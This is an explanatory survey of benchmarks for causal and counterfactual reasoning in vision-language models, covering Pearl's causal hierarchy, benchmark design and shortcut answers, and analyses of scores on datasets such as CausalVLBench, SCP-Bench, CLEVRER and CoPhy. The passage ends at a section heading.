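# Benchmarks for causal and counterfactual reasoning in vision-language models, and what their scores show

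## Background: causal questions about images and video

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmark questions about video concern what is visible or what happens, but a smaller, fast-growing group concerns causes. Some of these are plain why-questions. Others are counterfactual questions about how an observed case would have gone if one thing had been different, such as whether a cup would have stayed on the table if the dog had kept away.

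A model can often reach the right answer to a causal question about an image or video from general knowledge, the order of events or the wording of the question, so that answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the model understands how the scene works. Much of the research in this field aims to rule out these shortcuts or identify which one a model used.

Benchmarks for causal questions about images and video are recent. In 2019, two datasets of computer-generated video, CLEVRER and CoPhy, posed problems about colliding and falling objects. NExT-QA (2021) contains causal questions about real footage of everyday life. *What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) extended counterfactual questions to still images by adding imagined changes to ordinary questions about photographs. For example, a question about how many cats are in a room became one about how many would remain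 if the television were off. ACQUIRED, also from 2023, pairs real-life videos with counterfactual alternatives that people wrote. Several more benchmarks followed in 2025 and 2026. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) introduced CounterVQA, which has more than 700 videos and 3,000 question-answer pairs. The questions in *CaST-Bench* (2026) range from reasons and mechanisms to physical and social counterfactuals. *DMC-CF* (2026) uses real-world video and adds a second, changing set of questions because a fixed set may have appeared in models' training data. *SocialReasonBench* (2026), which identifies ACQUIRED as its closest forerunner, uses interactive stories whose plots branch at a decision.

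### From frames to an answer

Most current VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model produces the answer. The encoder starts by cutting the image into small squares. A frame of 336 by 336 pixels, in squares of 14 by 14, yields 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, the figure that *Dual-Signal Adaptive KV-Cache Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives for a standard set-up. (A token is the unit a language model reads and writes; in text it is a word or a piece of one.) The visual tokens and the tokens of the question then form one sequence, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making this process cheaper, expresses it as a product of probabilities. Written out, with V for the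 visual tokens, T for the text and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the successive tokens of the answer, it is:

p(answer | V, T) = p(y₁ | V, T) × p(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, T, y₁, y₂) × …

V and T both appear in every factor, but the formula allows the answer to stay the same when V changes. If the text alone makes one answer very likely, the model may give that answer whatever the video shows.

Video adds a further difficulty because the model receives only a selection of frames. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models by default take one frame per second and load them all in a single pass. Several newer versions also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which parts of the video to load and at what frame rate. Research set-ups often fix the number of frames instead, so the gap between frames grows with the length of the video, a limitation that *Membership Inference Attacks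 Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Sixteen frames spread over a minute are about four seconds apart. Two billiard balls touch for far less than a hundredth of a second, so the contact almost always falls between frames, and the model has to infer the collision from the frames before and after it.

Models also differ in how they learn which frame came first. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) distinguishes encoders that process frames mainly one by one from encoders that represent change across frames. *SlotVTG* (2026) places a short text such as "2.5s" after each frame's tokens, so the language model receives time partly as written numbers.

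### How benchmarks score the answers

In the multiple-choice format, the model returns the letter of one option, and random guessing among five options scores 20%. In the yes/no format, a program checks the model's answer against the stored one. Open answers need a judge, usually another language model. Zhang and colleagues describe two early examples: MM-Vet, which uses a language model as its evaluator, and MMBench, which uses ChatGPT to match the model's free answer to one of the given choices. An open format removes the hints that answer options give, but it introduces grading errors, since a language model may accept an explanation that is fluent but wrong.

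Question format can change a model's score substantially. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) tested one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 999 questions from NExT-QA. The model got 73.0% right when asked for an option letter, but 59.5% when asked a separate yes/no question about each option, with the one it accepted taken as its answer. Scored individually, 86.0% of those yes/no answers were correct, but answering "no" every time would score 80% because four of every five options are wrong.

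Similarly, two older open models, OpenFlamingo-9B and DeepSeek-VL2-27B, probably answered "no" to every question about causal structure in *CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025), a benchmark built on images of simple physical systems. One system has a pendulum, a lamp and a shadow. The pendulum's angle and the lamp's position each affect the shadow's length and position, so there are four causal links among twelve ordered pairs of variables. For each pair, the model had to say whether one variable directly causes the other to change. Both models scored two thirds, with no variation between runs, which is the score for answering "no" to all twelve. Their scores on the two other systems, 75.0% and 58.3%, also match answering "no" every time, since those systems have three and five links out of twelve. A reader who saw only the 75% score would be unlikely to realize this.

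### Structural causal models and the three levels

Determining the right answer to a causal question requires a description of how the scene works, and the standard tool for this is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. A causal graph is a drawing of the model, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect.

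The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this theory, uses the example of a match, oxygen and a fire; Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, works through it with coins. Suppose a crew films a sealed chamber once a day. Let M = 1 if someone strikes a match, O = 1 if the chamber holds oxygen, and F = 1 if there is a fire. The function for fire is "and", so F = 1 exactly when M = 1 and O = 1. If a fair coin lands heads, the crew lets in oxygen and strikes a match; otherwise it does neither. The camera can record the match and the fire, but not the oxygen or the coin.

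*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). An intervention, written do(·), sets one variable from outside while the rest of the system runs as before. In the chamber, each level has its own number.

| Level | Question about the chamber | Probability of fire |
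|---|---|---|
| Association | A clip shows someone striking a match. Is there a fire? | 1 |
| Intervention | A visitor strikes a match whatever the coin shows. Is there a fire? | 1/2 |
| Counterfactual | A clip shows no match and no fire. Would there have been a fire if someone had struck a match? | 0 |

In the recordings, match and fire always occur together, so P(F = 1 | M = 1) = 1. The visitor uses the match whether or not there is oxygen, and oxygen is present half the time, so P(F = 1 | do(M = 1)) = 1/2. The counterfactual question is about one particular day, and *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure for answering it.

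1. Abduction: infer the hidden state from the evidence. The clip shows no match, so the coin came up tails, so the chamber held no oxygen.
2. Action: change one thing. Strike out the rule that ties the match to the coin and write M = 1 in its place. The oxygen stays absent, because striking a match does not add any.
3. Prediction: run the altered model. M = 1 and O = 0 give F = 0. There would have been no fire.

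Skip the abduction step and the answer slides back to 1/2, the intervention's number, which is right for an average day and wrong for this one. How much abduction matters depends on what the viewer knows. Suppose two separate fair coins settle the match and the oxygen. A person who knows only that no fire broke out has three equally likely cases left: match without oxygen, oxygen without match, or neither. Oxygen is present in one of them, so a match would have started a fire with probability 1/3, which is Pearl's figure. If the clip also shows that nobody struck a match, the missing fire carries no news about the oxygen, and the answer goes back up to 1/2. (Pearl's formal definition takes both facts as given, so by that definition his example should come out at 1/2 as well.)

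*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a video as a partial and lossy record of an underlying world. The right answer to a counterfactual benchmark question depends on what viewers can infer about the parts of that world missing from the video, so two careful annotators who infer different things can give different answers without either making a mistake.

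Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. In their medical example, a drug appears to help patients but lowers survival overall. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not, yet 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did. The drug appears to help because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only naturally resistant people show, and 70% of those patients would have survived without it. The drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who went without it and died.

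Pearl concludes in *The Seven Tools* that systems which learn only from associations cannot reason about new actions or explain causes. That conclusion does not apply to VLMs without further argument, because their training text includes many descriptions of other people's interventions, such as lab reports, repair manuals and accident investigations. A model can learn many true causal statements from this text without inferring any of them from footage. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an argument by Zečević and colleagues that language models do this, repeating causal knowledge from training without understanding what causes what in the case at hand.

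### Causal dependence and causal reliance

Papers on causal benchmarks often use accuracy to measure both whether a model recognises causal dependence in a scene and whether its answer relies on the footage, though a model can do either without the other. One event causally depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different. Causal reliance means that changing the relevant evidence in the footage changes the model's answer.

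For example, a model might be shown a clip in which a dog runs into a table and a cup falls off, then asked, "Would the cup have fallen if the dog had stayed away?" It correctly answers no and explains that the jolt travelled through the table and tipped the cup. If it gives the same answer and explanation when every frame is blacked out, it has got the causal dependence right from the words "cup", "fallen" and "dog", without using the clip.

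Another model could simply compare times, answering no if the dog appears before the cup falls and yes if it appears afterwards. This model does rely on the footage, and its answer correctly changes to yes for a clip where the cup falls before the dog arrives. But it still answers no for a clip where the dog walks by without touching anything while a child pulls at the tablecloth. That answer wrongly implies that the dog caused the fall. Both models are right about the original clip, so a benchmark made only of clips like that one gives them the same score.

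Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy blacked out the video frames for small models they had trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Without the video, 48% of the models' correct answers on CLEVRER became wrong, compared with 29% on NExT-QA. These figures may understate how much the models relied on the video, because each option was scored as a separate yes/no answer and the correct answer for most options is "no". A model that defaults to "no" when it can't see the video keeps those points. A changed answer also doesn't show which part of the video the model had used, since the time-comparing model's answers would change too.

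### Why order in time works so well

A model that answers causal questions by comparing when events occur relies on temporal correlation, which means that two events regularly occur together or one after the other, whether or not one causes the other. The model uses this correlation as a shortcut, a cue that yields the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test.

In web video, assuming that an earlier event caused the next one is a good shortcut. An effect never precedes its cause, so the earlier event is a possible cause. People also choose what to film and keep. Someone who uploads a kitchen accident keeps the nudge and the crash and cuts the irrelevant minutes, and a cooking or repair video shows its steps in order because each one prepares the next. Neighbouring events in such clips are therefore probably causally linked far more often than neighbouring events on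 a street camera. However, *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* notes that adjacent events may co-occur without causal dependence, and even the easiest level of CounterVQA involves telling the two apart.

Suppose that in a hypothetical benchmark, the event just before the outcome caused it in 90% of the question clips. A model that always names the preceding event scores 90%, while a model that tries to work out the mechanism each time but gets one clip in eight wrong scores 87.5%. Sparse frame sampling favors the first model further, because frames four seconds apart often show the order of events even when they miss the moment of contact.

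## Stating what a score is meant to show

A score of 90% supports a claim about causal reasoning only if a model without that ability would score clearly lower. On the hypothetical benchmark just described, such a model would score about as well, because it could answer the questions by naming the preceding event. A designer therefore has to decide which claim the score should support before writing any questions. The term "causal reasoning" covers at least five different claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

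| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It recalls common causal facts (a dog that runs into a table can knock a cup off) | Right answers about familiar causes, with or without footage | Wrong answers about familiar causes, or answers that flip with the wording |
| 2. It recognises which known relation a scene shows (the dog, or the child pulling the tablecloth) | Right answers on clips that share a question but differ in the cause | The same answers to blacked-out or swapped footage |
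| 3. It works out an unfamiliar relation from the scene (a green light that also turns on a red one) | Right answers about rules that the designers invented and the footage makes clear | A fall to guessing level once the rule departs from common knowledge |
| 4. It predicts the effect of an intervention | Right predictions for actions missing from the footage, where correlation suggests something else | Predictions that follow the correlation |
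| 5. It answers counterfactuals about this particular case | Right answers where this case differs from the average one | The average-case answer, whatever the clip shows |

A right answer supports only the weakest claim that would explain it. If a model can answer from general knowledge about dogs, the answer supports only claim 1, even if the benchmark is titled as a test of counterfactuals. Even claim 2 requires ruling out the usual shortcuts, such as relying on order in time, which ISO-Bench targets, and answering without the video, which CausalPool targets.

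Success at one kind of question does not carry over to another. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the complete rules of small machines that turn inputs into outputs. DeepSeek R1 got 96% of steps right when it traced a machine forward, but only 32% when it had to pick out the inputs that an output had depended on. In one example, a bot puts a code change on hold because no reviewer has approved it. The change would have gone on hold whether or not it passed its tests, so the right answer leaves the tests out. More than 94% of the models' causal errors consisted of naming too much, such as including the tests in this example. The problems were all text, so errors in reading images cannot explain the gap.

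### What data can settle

Claims 4 and 5 are hard to support because of the causal hierarchy theorem, in which Bareinboim and colleagues proved a limit on what lower-level data can establish. In the sealed chamber example, a coin decided whether the crew let in oxygen and struck a match. Suppose a second chamber always holds oxygen, so the coin decides only whether the crew strikes a match. The two chambers produce identical recordings, with a match and a fire on half the days and neither on the rest. Yet a visitor who strikes a match gets a fire half the time in the first chamber and every time in the second. More recordings or computing power will not distinguish the two chambers.

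Experiments can likewise leave questions one level up, about counterfactuals, unanswered. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether lamp A lights, whatever the position of its switch. Lamp B also depends on a coin flip, but moving its switch reverses the result. Each lamp lights half the time with the switch up and half the time with it down, so a randomised trial finds no difference between them. But if a lamp is dark on one trial with its switch down, the type of lamp determines what would have happened with the switch up. Lamp A would have stayed dark, and lamp B would have lit. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the three levels, therefore accepts randomised trials as a basis for interventional answers but requires a structural model, or properties of one, for counterfactual answers.

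"Almost" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they form a set of measure zero among all causal models, like a single exact point on a board that a dart has zero probability of hitting.

The theorem applies to data without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues add that someone who knows the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, can compute the causal answer, and that partial knowledge such as a causal graph is sometimes enough. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure for checking whether a given set of assumptions and data determines the answer to a question. Benchmark designers could usefully run that check on every item. For example, school mechanics and a film of two billiard balls colliding are enough to work out what would have happened without the collision. A film of a closed box with a switch and a lamp may not be enough to answer any question of this kind. *CausalDS*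 (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for models that analyse data, includes the check in its marking by requiring the model to abstain where the causal graph leaves the answer open.

### The "causal parrots" argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case against the stronger claims, in a five-step argument about language models.

1. A language model learns from text, and not from measurements of the systems that the text describes.
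2. Nothing in its design states causal assumptions. It has no structural equations.
3. By the hierarchy theorem, no model can draw causal conclusions from purely observational data.
4. Language models nevertheless answer some causal questions correctly.
5. Their training text contains causal statements, and these statements go together with the matching questions. The correct answers come from that correlation, so the models recite causal facts without working anything out.

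Step 5 is a conjecture, which Zečević and colleagues formalise using a "meta-model", a causal model whose ordinary observations contain the answers to interventional questions about another causal model. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide whether a country is rich, whether its people like chocolate and whether it has good universities. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and its people like chocolate, and it wins many prizes if it is rich and has good universities. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then win many prizes, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. Nobody could work this out from a table of consumption and prizes alone, but a reader could learn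 it from an encyclopedia article explaining that wealth drives both.

The first step of the argument does not hold as stated for vision-language models, because they also learn from images and sometimes video. Zečević and colleagues explicitly left image-based models for later work. Step 2 is true of the design but does not settle what the network learns in training.

The chocolate example shows a weakness in the third step. The theorem limits what can be inferred from the table, but the article is a different kind of data because it reports the result of an intervention, or somebody's well-founded belief about one. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the theorem, and their conjecture depends on it.

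The theorem still matters for systems nobody has written about. If a clip shows an unfamiliar machine, the model has only the footage and whatever general assumptions carry over from similar machines. But the footage may contain interventions. Someone who presses a button at arbitrary moments, rather than whenever a lamp goes out, is running something close to an experiment. The theorem therefore applies in full only when the system is unfamiliar, the recording is passive, and general knowledge does not help. Few benchmark clips meet all three conditions, and a careful person could not answer causal questions about those clips either.

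Proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta-model behind the training text, showing that reciting its facts minimises the training error, and showing that models give those facts as answers. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two close to infeasible and tested only the third. Some of their results fit recitation well. GPT-3 gave a different causal graph when the question was reworded, and it answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers until the prompt hinted at a common mistake.

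Another result in the same paper fits the parrot claim less well. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were asked six questions about causal chains between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which no training text can have contained facts about. GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. A defender can reply that GPT-4 had absorbed the general pattern "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C". But applying a general rule to new material is much of what people mean by reasoning, and a conjecture that counts it as recitation no longer rules out much. The result is evidence against the strictest version of the parrot claim, but it falls far short of establishing claim 3, because six questions are very few and the prompt supplied the causal links.

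### When robustness requires a causal model

By contrast, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Good decisions are those with low regret, the gap between the agent's expected payoff and the best achievable one.

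The proof works by inferring an agent's probabilities from its choices. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly betting on whether there will be a fire, in a chamber that holds oxygen on 80% of days. A visitor strikes a match with probability q, and otherwise someone makes sure that there is no fire. The chance of fire is 0.8 × q, so a perfect agent switches its bet from "no fire" to "fire" at q = 0.625, where that chance passes one half. An observer who sees only the bets can then calculate the probability of fire after a struck match as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's choices under enough such mixtures reveal the whole causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the payoff.

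With imperfect agents the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and weak causal links may drop out. The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not influence the environment variables that affect its payoff. Answering a question about a video qualifies, but steering a robot does not. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title announces an extension to such cases.
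- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. If one answer were always best, an agent could be perfect and know nothing.
- The agent has to cope with every local intervention (fixing, shifting or otherwise remapping a variable without looking at the others) and every random mixture of them. The proof lets the agent know which change has occurred.
- The result holds for almost all environments, with finely tuned exceptions.

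The theorem is consistent with *Causal Parrots*, because Richens and Everitt prove what follows if an agent is robust, while Zečević and colleagues doubt that language models are robust. The theorem does weaken the popular inference that a system has no causal model because nobody built one in, since it holds for any architecture and any training method.

The theorem provides much less support for conclusions drawn from a single benchmark score. High accuracy on one fixed set of clips shows good performance in one environment, but the theorem requires good performance across all the listed changes. It also covers only interventions, not counterfactuals. The two lamps above have the same interventional probabilities, so an agent could handle every change to either lamp and still get the counterfactual wrong.

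### CausalVLBench

CausalVLBench, by Komanduri and colleagues, has tasks that appear to match claims 3, 4 and 5. Its images show the pendulum, a leaking glass of water with a ball in it, and a robot arm that presses buttons to turn on coloured lights. Each system has four variables. It tests nine models, which are mostly small and open, and none is current.

In the structure task, a model answers the yes/no questions about causal links from either a single image or a before-and-after pair. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 100% on the pendulum from single images. But a still image cannot show that moving the lamp moves the shadow and not the other way round, so the correct answers must have relied on prior knowledge, which is claim 1. For the water system, the instructions mention that the ball affects the water level, which is one of the three links the model has to find.

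The robot arm is a better test because its designers invented the rule that the blue and green lights also affect the red one. From single images, Qwen scored 75.5% and Gemini 73.2%, compared with 58.3% for answering "no" every time. With a second image showing the result of an intervention, which should help with this kind of rule, Gemini's score rose to 76.9% but Qwen's fell to 62.1%.

In the second task, models receive the causal graph and a before-and-after pair, and must identify which variable changed first. Random guessing among the pendulum's four variables would score 25% on average. Seven of the nine models scored between 24.8% and 31.9%, while Gemini scored 39.4% and Qwen scored 44.3%. Komanduri and colleagues noticed that some models named the lamp's position for most pairs, perhaps because the lamp is the most noticeable object.

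Scores are much higher on the counterfactual task. Without worked examples, Gemini got 83.4% on the pendulum, 80.3% on the water and 97.0% on the robot arm. The model receives the causal graph and the starting value of every variable, and has to give all four values after a stated change. Komanduri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the starting values inflates the score. Gemini scored 100% when the shadow's length was changed, which affects nothing else, but 69.7% when the pendulum's angle was changed. In the second case, the question states the new angle and the lamp's position stays the same, so only the two shadow values require causal reasoning. If Gemini got the angle and the lamp's position right, it got only about 39% of the shadow values right.

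The pendulum questions also don't need the counterfactual level. The angle and the lamp's position fix the shadow exactly, so there is no hidden state to infer from the image in the abduction step. The questions therefore test claim 4, although they are presented as testing claim 5. The water system comes closer to a real counterfactual, because the water level depends on the ball and on an amount of water that the question doesn't state. The model would have to infer that amount from the starting level and then hold it fixed.

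### SCP-Bench

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SCP*, use "causal" for something different: predicting spatial states that the camera has not yet shown, or inferring earlier ones. SCP stands for spatial causal prediction. Their benchmark, SCP-Bench, has 2,500 multiple-choice questions on 1,181 video clips. Annotators cut each clip in two, and the model sees one part and answers a question about the other, such as whether a fencer will lean forward to attack. About four fifths of the questions ask about what comes after the visible part. GPT-5 did best of the 23 models with 66.2%, against 89.6% for people. (GPT-5 also drafted the questions and wrote the wrong options, which may have favoured it.)

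The supplement to *SCP* acknowledges that the benchmark does not yet include interventions, counterfactuals or causal graphs. The benchmark's questions ask what usually goes with the visible part of a clip, which is association in Pearl's sense. None of them requires thinking about mechanisms, though a person may well answer them that way. Even a perfect score would support claim 2 at most, and the supplement's control experiments cast doubt on even that claim for the smaller models.

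| What the model received | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible part of the clip (normal test) | 47.5% | 50.5% | 43.8% |
| Question and options only | 42.0% | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| One frame, at the cut | 49.5% | 51.9% | 43.8% |
| Visible part, played backwards | 46.8% | 48.6% | 42.2% |
| The hidden part itself | 55.0% | 58.6% | 43.7% |

Removing the video lowered each of these models' scores by less than six points, though the supplement calls the loss substantial. Replacing the clip with a single frame left scores unchanged or slightly higher, and playing the clip in reverse lowered them by two points or less. The scores therefore depend very little on following how the scene develops.

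In the bottom row, the model could see the outcome and had nothing to predict, yet it still missed more than 40% of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B trails people by 42 points on the normal test, and showing it the outcome narrows the gap by only 7. Most of the gap must come from other difficulties, such as judging positions or adopting the viewpoint the question specifies. Zhao and colleagues read the same experiment as evidence that causal reasoning matters more than perception, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. They ran these controls only on small models, so the controls don't explain how GPT-5 reached 66.2%.

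### Causal understanding as something measurable

"Genuine causal understanding" can name something a test could measure if it is read behaviourally, as a pattern of answers. The designer specifies a class of scenes, a set of changes to them, a level of question and a tolerated error. The model understands those scenes to the extent that its answers stay correct across the changes. For example, a designer might claim that, on films of four-part machines with rules invented for the test, a model predicts the effect of changing any one part with at most 10% error, even with new camera angles and lighting. This claim is narrower than "understands causality", but another laboratory could refute it.

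Richens and Everitt strengthen the case for this reading. If the set of changes is broad enough, the pattern of answers contains all the information in a causal model, however the network stores it. The method also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. But a real test covers only some of the changes, and a network that had memorised enough facts could match a causal model on all of those. Zečević and colleagues similarly argue that if knowing causal facts and understanding them blur together, an observer who sees only the output cannot tell them apart.

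A mechanistic reading concerns whether the network contains a representation of the system and uses it to produce its answers. Richens and Everitt discuss a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the state of the board encoded in the model's activations and altered it there. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for boards outside the training distribution. This showed that the network used the encoding, which finding the encoding alone would not have shown.

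This is stronger evidence about how a model reaches its answers than any score is, and it bears directly on cases that a test left out. It is also much harder to get. The researchers needed access to the network's internals, and they knew what to look for because an Othello board has 64 squares and fixed rules. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for a kitchen video. A network can also base its answers on an internal model that is wrong about the scene, so a designer who finds an internal model still has to check the answers.

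## Choosing footage and fixing the right answers

To grade an answer to a counterfactual question, a benchmark designer needs to know what would have happened, which video of a real event does not show. For example, a video of a dog hitting a table and a cup falling does not show whether the cup would have fallen without the dog. The designer has to get that answer from another source, and the choice of footage determines which one.

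| Source of scenes | What fixes the counterfactual answer | Main doubt about the answer | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A second run with one thing changed | Whether a viewer could infer the settings that matter | Low: a few simple objects |
| Story with branches | The branch that the writers made | Whether real people would act that way | Medium: lifelike people, scripted behaviour |
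| Real footage | An annotator's judgement | Whether the judgement is right | High |
| Generated or edited video | The edit, or the generator's idea of what comes next | Whether the result obeys physics | Looks high, but can break physical laws |

### Rerunning a simulator

For *CLEVRER*, Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) made 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders that slide across a tabletop and collide. A physics engine computes the objects' paths, and a second program renders them as images. One question asks which event will happen without the gray object. The answer can be computed directly by removing only the gray object from the starting conditions, rerunning the physics engine and listing the collisions. As *PhysMind* (2026) points out, deleting the gray object's own collisions from the original list would not be enough. A sphere that the gray object had deflected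 would now continue on its original course and might hit something new.

For CLEVRER's explanatory questions, which ask what was responsible for an event, Yi and colleagues draw an arrow from each event to the next one involving the same object, then count every ancestor of an event in the resulting graph as responsible for it. If a sphere grazes a cube and then hits a cylinder, the graze counts as a cause of the second collision even if the sphere would have hit the cylinder anyway. Because these labels follow the order of events along an object's path, a high score on the explanatory questions is weaker evidence of causal reasoning than a high score on the counterfactual ones.

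In *CoPhy*, Baradel, Neverova and colleagues (2019) made the hidden state matter. A model sees a six-second run, such as a tower of blocks falling over, and then a changed starting picture in which someone has moved or removed a block. It has to predict where every object ends up. Both runs share the same masses, friction and gravity, which no single picture reveals. Each block weighs either 1 or 10 units, for example. For every set-up, at least two combinations of hidden values lead to clearly different outcomes, so a model cannot succeed reliably from the changed picture alone. It has to infer the hidden values from the first run, which is the abduction step in Pearl's procedure. (CoPhy asks for positions and not for words, so it suits specialised networks better than VLMs.)

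CoPhy's rule ensures that the hidden values matter, but not that the first run reveals them. Suppose a tower of three blocks leans slightly to the right and stands still, and someone then slides the top block further right. The tower may fall if the top block is the heavy one and hold if the middle block is. Since nothing moved in the first run, the video doesn't show which is heavier. *Filtered-CoPhy* (2022) excludes such cases by formally requiring that no two sets of hidden values produce the same observed run but different counterfactual outcomes. This condition is the clearest available test of whether a counterfactual question about a video has one right answer.

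A designer with a simulator should add a tolerance to this test by running each question a few dozen times with slightly different starting values and dropping the questions whose answers change. This would remove questions that viewers can't answer from the footage, since they can only estimate speeds and angles, and a tiny difference at the start of a chain of collisions can turn a hit into a miss.

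Simulated scenes also allow very large training sets, which makes scores harder to interpret. A model has to judge up to four options correctly to get credit for a CLEVRER counterfactual question. In 2019 the best ordinary neural network that Yi and colleagues tested did so on 25.1% of questions, against 10.3% for random guessing, although it got 86.4% of the descriptive questions right. A later system, described in *Think before You Simulate* (Ishay, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reached 90.7% on the counterfactual questions. It combines object tracking, a causal graph and a simulator, all fitted to this one kind of scene, so its score is little evidence of what a general VLM can do. *Asking the World* (2026) still uses CLEVRER, evaluating a new system on 1,000 of its videos.

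### Questions that the video already settles

A counterfactual question can have a definite answer without requiring counterfactual reasoning. If it asks what would happen without an object that never touched anything, the answer is what happened in the video. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) reports this problem in CLEVRER. Its network, Aloe, scored 75% on all counterfactual questions but 59.8% on those where the removed object hits something and a description of the video does not give the answer.

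Ishay and colleagues turned the distinction into a procedure. They draw a graph with a point for each object at the time of each collision. Arrows run forward along each object's own history, and in both directions between two objects that collide. An object counts as affected from the moment a chain of arrows leads to it from the removed object. The answer to "would these two objects collide?" is then *determined* in three cases:

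- It is yes if the two collide in the video before the removal has affected either of them.
- It is no if one of the two is the removed object.
- It is also no if the removal affects neither of them and they do not collide in the video.

In one of their examples, cyan hits green at frame 30, green hits blue at frame 55, and purple hits cyan at frame 100. Removing blue affects green from frame 55 on, but it doesn't affect cyan, whose only contact with green came earlier. So purple still hits cyan, even though that happens long after blue's collision. Green no longer bounces off blue, so only a simulation can determine whether it would hit the orange object.

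They applied the procedure to CRAFT, a dataset of 10,000 simulated videos with ramps, baskets and falling objects. About a third of the counterfactual test questions (1,128 of 3,489) had determined answers. OpenAI's June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the questions from written descriptions of the events, without the video. GPT-4 scored about 92% on the determined questions. Its overall scores on the two halves of the test were 77.9% and 81.2%, which implies about 71% and 75% on the questions without determined answers. GPT-3.5 scored close to chance on both kinds of question.

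The share is larger in CLEVRER. Under the same procedure, 20,558 of the 33,051 counterfactual answer options in the validation set (62%) counted as determined. A model could get most of those right by describing what happens in the video and checking only whether the question mentions the removed object. Benchmarks with simulated scenes should therefore report scores separately for determined and undetermined questions, because only the undetermined ones test whether a model can work out how events would have changed.

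The procedure is an approximation, because removing an object can also cause new events. In another example from Ishay and colleagues, a blue object keeps a green one out of the way while purple and cyan collide. Without blue, green hits cyan first and knocks it off its path, so purple misses it. The graph still gives "yes, they collide", because blue played no part in the original collision. Such cases are rare in CRAFT, where the rule was right on 98% to 99% of the determined questions, but they may be common in a busy kitchen or a street scene.

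### When a counterfactual has one right answer

Outside a simulator, a counterfactual question often doesn't specify what happened instead. "If the dog had stayed away" could mean that the dog slept in the next room, or that it barked behind the door and startled the child who was holding the tablecloth. The usual convention is to make the smallest change that fits the wording and hold fixed everything that the changed event did not influence. Annotators apply this convention differently unless the question specifies what happened instead and when, as in "Suppose the dog had stayed asleep in its basket the whole time."

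The right answer to a counterfactual question is harder to fix when the footage shows people, because a person who cannot do one thing, unlike a billiard ball, usually does another. Suppose the question is whether a pan would have kept burning if the cook had not found the lid. The cook might have reached for a wet towel, or run. The question can state what the person does instead ("the cook stands still"), or ask only about the next second or so, before anybody could react. Questions about what people would have decided are legitimate too, but they test social prediction, and several answers may be reasonable.

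Some scenes have more than one possible cause. Suppose the dog runs into the table while the child is about to pull the cloth, and either would bring the cup down. The dog caused the fall, but without the dog the cup would have fallen a moment later, because the child's pull is a backup cause. If the bump and the pull instead happen together and each is strong enough, removing only one doesn't prevent the fall. If D is the bump, C the pull and F the fall, the rule is F = D or C. When D and C are both 1, F stays at 1 unless both are set to 0.

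| Scene | Did the dog make the cup fall? | Would the cup have stayed up without the dog? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dog touches the table | Yes | Yes |
| The dog hits the table just before the child would pull | Yes | No |
| Bump and pull arrive together, each strong enough | Yes, on most accounts, along with the child | No |
| The dog walks past and the child pulls | No | No |

The last three scenes have the same answer in the right-hand column but not in the middle one. An annotator who treats "what caused it?" and "would it have happened anyway?" as the same question will mislabel the second and third scenes. The safest approach for a benchmark is to ask the two questions separately, and to ask about removing both causes when a scene has two.

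### Computed answers in realistic pictures

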